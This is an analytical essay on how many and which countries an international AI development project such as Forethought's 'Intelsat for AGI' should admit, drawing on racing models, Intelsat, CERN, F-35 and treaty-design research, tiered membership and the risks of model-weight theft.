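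With full information, a project that merged five bitter rivals into two would cut the risk from 67% to 42%. But if it merged three teams into two and raised the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would rise from 32% to 42%. A small project can therefore remove competitors and still make the race more dangerous if it antagonises those that remain. Forethought's plan to bar countries not in good standing from all AI-related trade could easily antagonise China.

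The model measures competition by the number of teams, and most countries have no team at the frontier. Bringing several American companies into one project would remove competitors even if no other country joined, while admitting New Zealand would remove none. If China joined and brought in its companies, the project might have no serious rivals left, and a single team would have no reason to neglect safety. The racing argument is therefore a strong reason to admit China but a weak reason to expand from nine members to thirty. It is also a reason against the bridge-power partnership, which would add a team. The model probably overstates the effect of adding that team, because it draws every team's capability from the same range, whereas a new European laboratory would start well behind.

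In these examples, the risk also rises as teams learn more about one another. A large membership makes secrets harder to keep, so rivals would have a better idea of how close they were. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to agree on anything.

The best reply to the racing argument is that a project with a big enough lead can be careful without being overtaken. In the model, a leader that is ahead by at least e takes full precautions if everyone has full information. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise be run, partly so that it could slow down at dangerous moments. This might work without China. But the model leaves out theft, sabotage and war, and a rival would have more reason to try all three if it were falling far behind.

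### Intersputnik, the Soviet alternative to Intelsat

The Soviet Union, the one major rival left outside Intelsat, started a competing organisation. It was invited to join Intelsat in 1964, but it would have received 0.5% of the votes against 61% for the United States, according to the CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), a declassified memorandum. Moscow also objected to Intelsat's aim of a single global system and to its requirement that members belong to the International Telecommunication Union, a rule that excluded China, East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam.

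In April 1967, the Soviet Union presented a draft for its own satellite organisation to eight other communist countries. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the INTERSPUTNIK International System* (1971) gave each member one vote and let a two-thirds majority decide when they could not all agree. A member that voted against a decision and objected in writing did not have to follow it. The CIA expected this equality to be mostly for show, because only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites.

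The Intersputnik agreement took about four and a half years to go from first draft to signing in November 1971, even with only nine members. By May 1972, Intelsat had 83 members, seven working satellites and more than 50 ground stations, while Intersputnik was still testing a prototype. Intersputnik was open to any state but had only 25 members by 2009 (Intersputnik, 2009). Somalia later became the twenty-sixth, according to Intersputnik's *New Horizons*.

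Leaving the Soviet Union out therefore did Intelsat little harm. The Soviets even agreed to use Intelsat satellites for part of their hotline with Washington, and asked about using some of the system commercially.

An AI project could not count on Intelsat's luck. Intelsat attracted countries because a telephone network becomes more useful to each country as others connect to it, but an AI model works just as well if only one country uses it. A second AI developer that skipped safety tests could also harm everyone, whereas a second satellite network did not endanger the first.

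Intelsat's vote shares may be the more useful lesson. The Soviet Union could have joined, but on terms it was never likely to accept. Forethought's proposal would let later investors, including China, buy up to 23% of the equity in total. If China bought all of it, it would have far more than the Soviet Union's 0.5%, but still less than half the American share and none of the founders' rights.

### Researchers, money and chips

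America's allies have little computing power to contribute. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 countries combined. Adding all six to an American project would increase its computing power by about 7%.

They matter much more as suppliers. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, the Netherlands has a monopoly on the machines that print them, and two Japanese companies make around half of the silicon wafers, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

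Leaving countries out could also make the project harder to fund. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members invest in proportion to their equity, the eight founders other than the United States would have to contribute $150 billion of that, or about $19 billion each on average. Later investors would supply up to $230 billion, and some of the most likely, such as the Gulf states, are not on the list of founders.

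Leading researchers are harder to get than chips or data. Abecassis and colleagues think Meta had plenty of chips and data but struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers. Forethought suggests that foreign researchers may become nervous about helping to build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant. In an extreme case, their governments could ban them from working on American projects.

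American companies already buy chips made in Taiwan, hire foreign researchers and accept money from the Gulf without giving those governments a vote. But the project would want more than ordinary customers get. Forethought hopes for first place in the queue for new chips, a big expansion of production, and promises not to supply countries that break the rules. Governments are more likely to agree to that if they have a share in the result. Since only a few countries control these supplies, this argument justifies perhaps half a dozen carefully chosen members, which is roughly what Forethought proposes, with one large exception.

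### Leaving out Taiwan

Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope that China will eventually join, but its draft treaty invites both China and Taiwan, with Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei". Both already belong to the World Trade Organization, which China joined in December 2001 and Taiwan in January 2002.

The drawback is that the project would rely heavily on Taiwan, whose government would not have a founder's vote. TSMC would have to expand its factories and, if China was not in good standing, turn away customers there, all for an organisation that had given China's membership priority over Taiwan's. Taiwan might still cooperate, because it depends on American support, but it would have good reason to ask for something in return.

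In the racing model, two bitter rivals that know everything about each other face a 42% risk of disaster, which falls to zero if they merge. Roughly, then, each increase of ten percentage points in the chance that China joins would reduce the risk by about four points. If Taiwan's absence raised that chance by only one or two points, a small disruption to the chip supply could outweigh the benefit. Forethought doesn't estimate the increase, and it may well be tiny, because China could easily object more to the American majority than to Taiwan's seat.

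The United States works with Taiwan on Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact, even though Taiwan has not signed it. When the pact launched in December 2025, a senior US official said that Taiwan had been "at the table" (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit*, 2025). In January, the two governments signed a separate statement endorsing the pact's principles (Taipei Times, 2026). Taiwan sent a deputy minister to the June summit as a non-signatory participant (Focus Taiwan, 2026). American officials have hinted that Taiwan may eventually sign the pact (Stimson Center, *All-In on AI*).

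An AI project could copy this arrangement through a side agreement with Taiwan that exchanged guaranteed chips for guaranteed access to the model. That agreement would be harder to write, because Taiwan would give up far more than it does in Pax Silica. There is also no sign that keeping Taiwan's name off the Pax Silica declaration has made China more cooperative.

### Who gets to decide

The nine proposed founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population, but their major decisions would affect everyone. Forethought's draft treaty is an interim agreement, but it might not be replaced until five years after AGI is developed or until 2045, whichever comes first. Some of the founders' decisions might be impossible to reverse by then.

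Excluding countries is unfair to the people affected and may also make the project less effective. A government is more likely to give up training its own large models if it helped write the rule requiring it to. Many researchers might also prefer to work for a project that more of the world accepts.

Forethought replies that the realistic alternatives are worse. If the United States or a private company would otherwise build AGI alone, giving eight more governments a vote is an improvement, even if about 180 others still have none. That seems right, but it compares nine members with one, and it is harder to choose between nine and ten or fifteen. Admitting India alone would raise the founders' share of the world's population to roughly 27% and add one more negotiator and one more set of export permissions.

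Inviting every country also raises a legitimacy problem, because many governments do not answer to their people. Forethought prefers a group of democracies to a universal body because it expects democracies to do more moral reflection and to compromise more readily. That is a reason to choose members carefully, but Forethought's list omits several large democracies, including India, Brazil and Indonesia.

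### Restraining the United States

One of Forethought's main aims is to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence. It argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so even if one member elected a leader who did, most of the others probably would not.

Suppose an American government wanted to misuse the project and needed the approval of two thirds of the founders, counting itself. If each partner independently had a 20% chance of agreeing, the plan would succeed 36% of the time with three founders, 1% of the time with nine, and almost never with thirty. So the first few partners provide most of the protection.

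The partners provide restraint only if they decide independently. All eight depend on the United States for some of their security, so American pressure could move several of them at once. If they always voted together, the chance would be 20% however many there were. One country used to disagreeing with Washington might therefore add more restraint than several close allies, but Washington would tend to trust it less with secret technology.

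Forethought suggests that the other democracies form a coalition first and then negotiate with the United States together. They could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI, or start an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that challenged Boeing. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they should begin soon, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls further ahead. It suggests that one of their first demands be transparency about how the US government's most powerful models are meant to behave.

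But the United States can also refuse to join. It might stay out if other members could reliably overrule it, and then even excellent rules would not cover American models. Recent agreements give some idea of what the US government will accept.

### What governments have joined so far

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, and 25 governments had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Nine of them, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined in the week of the June summit. Thirty-five countries backed a looser statement about the opportunities of AI.

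The pact requires little of its members. It covers minerals, energy, chips and data centres, and Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, stresses flexibility and practical projects in *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that ten members signed a further declaration on protecting supply chains in November. The declaration set up five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Fewer than half of the members took even this modest step at first, though more may sign later.

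Membership did not protect Singapore from American export controls either. It was among the first seven signatories, and 11 months later the Bureau of Industry and Security added it to the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips.

The signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, promised common methods for testing frontier models, warnings about serious incidents, and ways for developers to shut their models down. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies on the day after the meeting. The text on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

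China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The commitments were mild and included no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

Washington seems to care more about what an agreement does and who runs it than about how many countries join. The Paris Call had nine governments, the same number as Forethought's founders, and did not include the United States. Pax Silica had 25, and the United States led it. A safety agreement that restrained American companies might struggle to get an American signature whatever its size. An AI project that strengthened American industry might keep Washington interested even with fairly many partners, at least until those partners asked for real control.

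### Pooling, leverage and access

Building frontier models together is only one way for countries other than the United States and China to avoid being left behind in AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies. A country can specialise in something others need, align itself with one of the two superpowers, share resources with other countries, or hedge by using several suppliers.

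| Approach | Example | Does it create another frontier developer? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool development | Bridge-power partnership, EFAI | Yes, if it succeeds | Needs chips that the United States can withhold |
| Gain leverage | Dutch chip-making machines | No | Others may learn to do without them |
| Negotiate access | The United Arab Emirates' part in the American Stargate data-centre programme | No | The supplier can change its mind |

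The case for pooling rests on doubts about the alternatives, such as waiting a few months and using free models that developers have released openly. Abecassis and colleagues object that some licences forbid military use, and that governments will probably stop companies from releasing the most dangerous models. Countries that relied on these models would then fall further behind, with no frontier laboratory of their own to help them catch up.

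In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, recommends that a joint laboratory copy the structure of a frontier AI company, give its engineers enormous computing power and leave them alone. Governments would have to treat the money like spending on a warplane and not expect a profit. He expects the United States to resist, perhaps by imposing tariffs, banning chip exports or sharing less intelligence. He concludes that the project probably won't happen (Reed, 2026).

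*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two co-authors, 2026), a paper by Carnegie researchers, puts more emphasis on leverage. It argues that the best strategy for middle powers depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap ones. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the means and motive to restrict access, so other countries will need something it cannot easily replace. If the gap is small, they can use cheaper models and would gain much less from a frontier laboratory of their own. A position in the supply chain is useful in almost every future the paper considers.

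Access alone is the weakest of these positions. In 2026, Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, and less than two weeks later the June order cut them off. Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to get written terms for their access, including the conditions for suspending it.

In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) agrees with Brookings that middle powers can gain from working together, and prefers trusted partnerships with complementary strengths to attempts at full independence. Chatham House thinks small groups, such as the Nordic or Gulf states, may coordinate more easily than the whole European Union. So the argument for few members also applies to projects without the United States.

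Pooling and leverage may depend on each other. In Leicht's plan, a joint laboratory survives American retaliation through threats to withhold supplies such as ASML's machines, and only the Dutch government could threaten to withhold those machines. The Netherlands already belongs to EFAI and Pax Silica, has signed the Paris Call, and is on Forethought's list of founders. If the United States and Europe each started a project and wanted priority for the same machines, the Netherlands would have to choose which project to favor.

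## Admitting members in stages and with different rights

Letting countries join at different times or with different rights eases the choice between a small project and a wide one. Forethought's paper on Intelsat suggests that a few founders could have full access to the technology while a larger group has less. India, for example, might buy a vote some years after the founding, and China might use the finished model without holding its weights. The founders would keep most of the speed and secrecy of a small group and gain some of the money and goodwill that come with a wider one.

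This compromise could fail if latecomers weakened what the founders had agreed, or if the founders never gave latecomers a real say.

### Starting with the most committed states

Political scientists call a treaty broad if many states join it and deep if it asks a lot of them. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) notes that many international organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually want, and argues that this can be a rational strategy. In the paper's model, members vote on a single policy that binds them all.

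In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) illustrates the model with eleven states that pollute the same body of water. State 1 wants the strictest limit on pollution and state 11 the loosest. If all eleven vote by simple majority, they adopt the limit state 6 prefers, because it is in the middle. If only the five strictest states join, they adopt the limit state 3 prefers.

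Downs and his colleagues assumed a two-thirds rule, under which the order of entry matters too. Suppose the members start without a limit and vote on each step towards a stricter one. Five founders need four votes for each step, so they stop at state 4's preferred limit, because only three of them want to go further. The other six states join later, once they want the benefits of membership enough to accept that limit. Seven of the eleven members would then like to loosen the limit, but that takes eight votes, so it stays. If all eleven had started together, they would have needed eight votes for each step and stopped at state 8's much looser limit.

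Starting with a small group lets the strictest states set terms that later members can't easily undo. But the states left waiting go on polluting as much as they like, and some may never join.

### When members take on different duties

Gilligan argues that the conflict between breadth and depth comes from assuming that every member must follow the same policy. If a treaty can set a different limit for each state, a reluctant state can join on easy terms without loosening anyone else's. In a pollution treaty, for example, that state wants permission to pollute more itself, but gains nothing if its neighbours do.

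In Gilligan's example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. One of the four has an advantage in the bargaining because it proposes the treaty.

| Pollution from | All five states sign | The heaviest polluter stays out |
|---|---|---|
| The proposing state | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three similar states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| The heaviest polluter | 1.34 | 2.00 |
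| All five together | 2.18 | 3.47 |

The broader treaty is also deeper for most members. The three similar states accept much stricter limits because the heaviest polluter is cutting back too.

But the heaviest polluter would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from the others' cuts without making any. Gilligan keeps it in by assuming that if any invited state refuses, there is no treaty and talks go to another round. In practice, states can often refuse while the rest go ahead. Barrett's model of environmental treaties allows this, which is why it produces such small coalitions.

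The evidence from trade is mixed. Gilligan points out that the founders of GATT invited states widely and soon admitted India, one of the world's most protectionist countries. Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, later measured how much GATT and the WTO increased trade between their members. The effect of each was largest when it had the fewest members, and eventually became statistically insignificant as more countries joined. This counts against Gilligan's choice of example, though later members may have had less trade to gain.

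Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, offer a way to reconcile the two views. They argue that large groups make shallower first agreements because their members want different things, but expect no such trade-off between size and depth in follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* similarly finds, in a theoretical model, that a climate coalition can start small and grow large. Both papers support admitting members in stages.

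Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) object in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that depth has several dimensions, so a simple choice between depth and participation is probably misleading. An AI project is a good example, because only some of its duties have to be the same for every member.

Decisions about which values to give the AI model and when to release its weights would apply to every member. For these decisions, the model by Downs and his colleagues fits better, and the project has good reason to begin with states that broadly agree. Gilligan's argument applies to how much members pay, whether they host data centres and what they may see, because these terms could differ much more between members. Gilligan also discusses a model by London, Slantchev and Stone in which a leading state asks every member for the same percentage of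 its national income. The leader may then exclude small states, because they would accept only a low rate. An AI project could avoid that problem by letting New Zealand pay a lower rate than Germany.

Limits on national training are harder to vary between members. Forethought's draft treaty sets the same threshold, 10²⁷ operations, for everyone. Suppose China would accept only a limit ten times higher. In Gilligan's model, the other members should welcome this, since any cut in pollution helps. But a single sufficiently dangerous model could cause a catastrophe even if every other country showed restraint. The United States would also object if a looser limit let China take the lead, whereas the states in Gilligan's model don't care who is ahead. Different training limits might therefore work for countries far from the frontier but not for China, the rival whose participation matters most.

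### The tiers in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan for Intelsat for AGI sorts the world into five groups.

| Group | What it gives | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members | Money in proportion to equity; no unapproved training above the threshold | Votes, profits, frontier chips, part of the encrypted weights, access to the kill switches |
| Later member states | The same, with equity bought from the remaining 23% | Votes and profits in proportion to equity, frontier chips |
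| Companies and individuals | Money for equity from the same 23% | Profits but no votes |
| Non-members in good standing | No unapproved training above the threshold; no cyberattacks or other aggression against members | Cheap but restricted use of the models, trade in AI products, shares in the reserved 10%, promises to respect their sovereignty |
| States not in good standing | Nothing | No AI-related trade |

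Later members could have more votes than some founders but less physical control. A country that bought 5% of the equity would have more votes than most of the eight smaller founders, which share 15%. But it would hold no part of the encrypted weights and have no access to a kill switch, so if the United States ignored the votes, the country would depend on the founders to restrain it.

Even some founders might have little influence, because the board would include only countries with more than 1% of the investment. Forethought doesn't explain how the eight would divide their 15%, but if they did so in proportion to GDP, New Zealand would get roughly 0.2% and no seat. To reach 1% of a $1 trillion training run, it would have to pay $10 billion, about 4% of its annual output.

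Countries in good standing would get some of the benefits without having to invest. Half of the 10% stake reserved for them would be shared equally among countries and the other half by population. If all 184 United Nations members outside the founding group qualified and the project were worth $1 trillion, India's share would be worth about $10 billion (around $7 per person) and Iceland's about $275 million (around $700 per person). Because the formula favours small countries, it might help the project win support at the United Nations, but it would be a poor way to reduce global poverty.

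Even a non-member in good standing, which had kept every promise, would apparently lose access to chips that it may be able to buy today, because the draft treaty lists the right to buy frontier chips (Nvidia's H100 or better) as a benefit for members. Brazil, for example, would have to join or rent computing power from a member.

The project would decide by a two-thirds vote which countries were in good standing. A country could therefore follow the rules and still lose its AI trade because its competitors voted against it. The remaining countries would also gain from each expulsion, because they would divide the same 10% among fewer states. An independent inspectorate applying published tests would make the promise more credible, especially to China, which would otherwise have to trust a board with an American majority or near-majority.

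### Splitting the encrypted weights

Under Forethought's plan, six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Cutting the file into nine pieces would not work, because the project would then need all nine pieces.

Cryptographers have had a solution, called secret sharing, since 1979. A simple version uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. If the secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, anyone with two points can calculate it, but a single point gives no information about it. A six-of-nine version uses a curve that takes six points to determine, and gives each of the nine founders one point. The project could encrypt the frontier model's weights with a single key and split the key rather than the weights, because the key is far smaller.

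This would protect stored weights well. If each founder independently had a 2% chance each year of losing its piece to a thief, the chance of thieves getting at least six pieces in a year would be about one in 200 million. The founders would face a greater risk of locking themselves out, because any four governments could stop the other five from using the weights.

The protection is much weaker once the model is running. In normal use, the chips need the weights in readable form. After six founders agree to unlock them, working copies therefore exist in every data centre that runs the model, including those outside the United States. A thief, or a government that wanted to seize the model, would ignore the nine pieces of the key and try to break into one of those buildings or recruit someone who worked there.

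### How tiers change the risk of theft

The risk of a leak therefore depends largely on how many members have working copies of the model or direct access to them. Suppose each full member has an independent 2% chance of a serious leak each year, and a limited member, which can only send requests to the model, has a 0.2% chance. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. With n full members, the chance that at least one has a serious leak in a given year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

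| Membership | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 full members | 17% | 60% |
| 30 full members | 45% | 95% |
| 9 full and 21 limited members | 20% | 67% |

On these assumptions, tiers let the project admit 21 more countries while adding about three percentage points of risk a year, instead of 29 points. Better security could help even more. If the nine full members each halved their risk to 1%, the yearly chance of a leak among them would fall from 17% to 9%.

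Real members would not be equally secure. If eight had a 0.5% chance of a leak and the ninth had a 14% chance, the average would still be 2% and the total risk would still be about 17%. But removing the ninth member would cut the total to 4%, while removing any other would barely change it. A foreign intelligence service would also look for the weakest member instead of choosing targets at random.

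The weak point may be a company rather than a government. In 2016, a hacker stole about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it about the F-35 fighter, from a small Australian subcontractor. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes and has capable security services, but those services didn't manage the subcontractor's computers.

Leaks would not be independent either, because members would share software, suppliers and staff. If every leak came from one flaw in a shared system, and such a flaw had a 2% chance of appearing each year, the annual risk would be 2% whether the project had nine members or thirty. But a shared network can also let a thief who breaks into one member's computers reach another's files, which would make limited members a greater risk. If the annual risk from each were 1% instead of 0.2%, the project with 21 of them would have a 32% chance of a leak each year. Tiers reduce theft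 only if the project keeps the systems that limited members use separate from those that hold the weights.

The calculation also assumes that the number of actors trying to steal the weights is fixed. Forethought wants non-members to benefit from the project partly so that they have less reason to steal them. If admitting 21 limited members, including China, halved the risk at each of the nine full members, the total yearly risk would be 12%, lower than with the nine alone, though China might take the benefits and keep spying.

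Government involvement could also reduce the risk. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. A few governments with strong security agencies could therefore protect the weights better than a company acting alone, even though more people would have access to them. This supports having a small group of capable full members, but it gives little reason to let thirty governments hold copies.

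### Tiers at CERN and in the F-35 programme

CERN grew from 12 founding members to 25 by 2025, and it also has associate members, including India, Pakistan and Brazil. Associates can pay as little as a tenth of what full membership would cost them. Their companies can compete for some CERN contracts and their citizens for some jobs, but they have no vote in the CERN Council. For some countries, associate membership is a trial period, while others stay associates indefinitely. Israel became an associate in 2011 and a full member about two years later. Slovenia became an associate in 2017 and a full member in 2025.

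CERN could open up to new members this easily because it publishes its results. Each full member has one vote, so the others lose some influence when a country joins, but the new member brings money and learns no secrets.

The F-35 programme, which Belfield prefers as a model for an AI project, began its development phase with eight partner countries at three levels below the United States. Britain was the only Level 1 partner and contributed about $2 billion. Italy and the Netherlands, at Level 2, paid about $1 billion and $800 million. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey, at Level 3, each paid between $125 million and $175 million. Partners at higher levels had more influence over the design and more staff in the programme office. Countries such as Japan and South Korea later bought the aircraft without becoming partners.

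In 2009, the United States said it would not give any partner the aircraft's software source code, not even Britain, which was at the top level and had paid far more than the others. In 2019, it expelled Turkey for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkish companies were making parts for the aircraft.

An AI project would probably resemble the F-35 programme more than CERN, because its most valuable product would be a secret with military uses. The F-35 programme shows that governments will pay for partial access and that the leading state can remove a partner without ending the project. It is less encouraging for an ally that hopes to earn full access over time, because Britain's money bought it influence over the aircraft but not access to its code. An ally without an AI model's training code or weights would find it much harder to check what the model had been trained to do.

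### Whether founders later share control

Intelsat is the best evidence that founders can give up power they already hold. Its interim agreement, published by the UK Foreign Office, limited newcomers' original votes to a combined 17%. Only members with at least 1.5% of the votes, alone or as a group, could have a representative on the governing committee. Founders that already had a representative kept one even if newcomers reduced their share below 1.5%.

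Intelsat had about 69 members by the time of the talks on a permanent agreement, according to an interview for the COMSAT History Project. About 50 of them were newcomers. If the newcomers shared the full 17% equally, each had about a third of a percentage point, and five would have had to combine their shares to get one representative. The wider membership wanted to end American dominance of the organisation.

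The newcomers got much of what they wanted in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973. Votes on the new Board of Governors still depended on use of the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40%, and the other governors divided any excess equally. Five small members from the same region could share a governor, however little they had invested, but the number of these seats was limited. All members also had one vote each in a new assembly, which dealt with general policy but mostly made recommendations.

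The United States kept a strong position because important decisions normally needed two thirds of the votes, so a member with 40% could block them. But the board could also pass a decision if all but three governors agreed, whatever their shares, so seventeen governors on a board of twenty could overrule the United States.

Comsat gradually lost its role as Intelsat's manager. The agreement gave it a management contract until the end of the sixth year, in early 1979, but a director general responsible to the board had to take over supervising Comsat by the end of 1976. The slow handover gave Intelsat time to build up its own staff and kept the satellites running. An AI project could use a similar transition if an American company trained its first models, but six years would cover three to six generations of models at the pace Belfield expects.

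The United States accepted these losses even though it could have kept its majority by refusing every proposal, since the interim agreement would have stayed in force until a new one replaced it. But it expected its technical lead to shrink, and it needed other countries' ground stations. It had also created Intelsat largely to win friends abroad, and angering the members would have defeated that purpose.

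Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to trade away influence if its dominance in AI grows. This is a serious objection to relying on staged membership. If AI systems took over much of AI research, an early lead could widen quickly, and the founders might soon no longer need anyone else's chips, money or researchers. Latecomers would then have nothing to offer in return for a greater say. The eight smaller founders might not help them either, because every new vote would dilute their own.

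Forethought's draft treaty sets a deadline for definitive arrangements but doesn't say what happens if the members fail to agree. The deadline could also be as late as five years after AGI, and other countries might have less bargaining power by then. They need the new terms before AGI gives the founders a decisive advantage.

The treaty could instead change the shares automatically. If the American share fell by two percentage points a year from 52%, the United States would lose its majority in the second year and reach Intelsat's 40% after six. It would then have to break the treaty to keep its majority, whereas under the current draft it could refuse to agree to anything new. But this schedule would make the United States less likely to sign, and a government with overwhelming AI might be willing to break the treaty.

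Newcomers would have firmer protection if the founders gave them some physical control early on. Suppose six more countries each received a piece of the key to the model weights, and the rule still required two-thirds of the key holders to agree. Unlocking a new model would then take ten of the fifteen holders, so the nine founders would need at least one newcomer. The founders could still use any copies they had already unlocked. They could also train another model with a new key, unless some of the data centres they needed were on the newcomers' territory.
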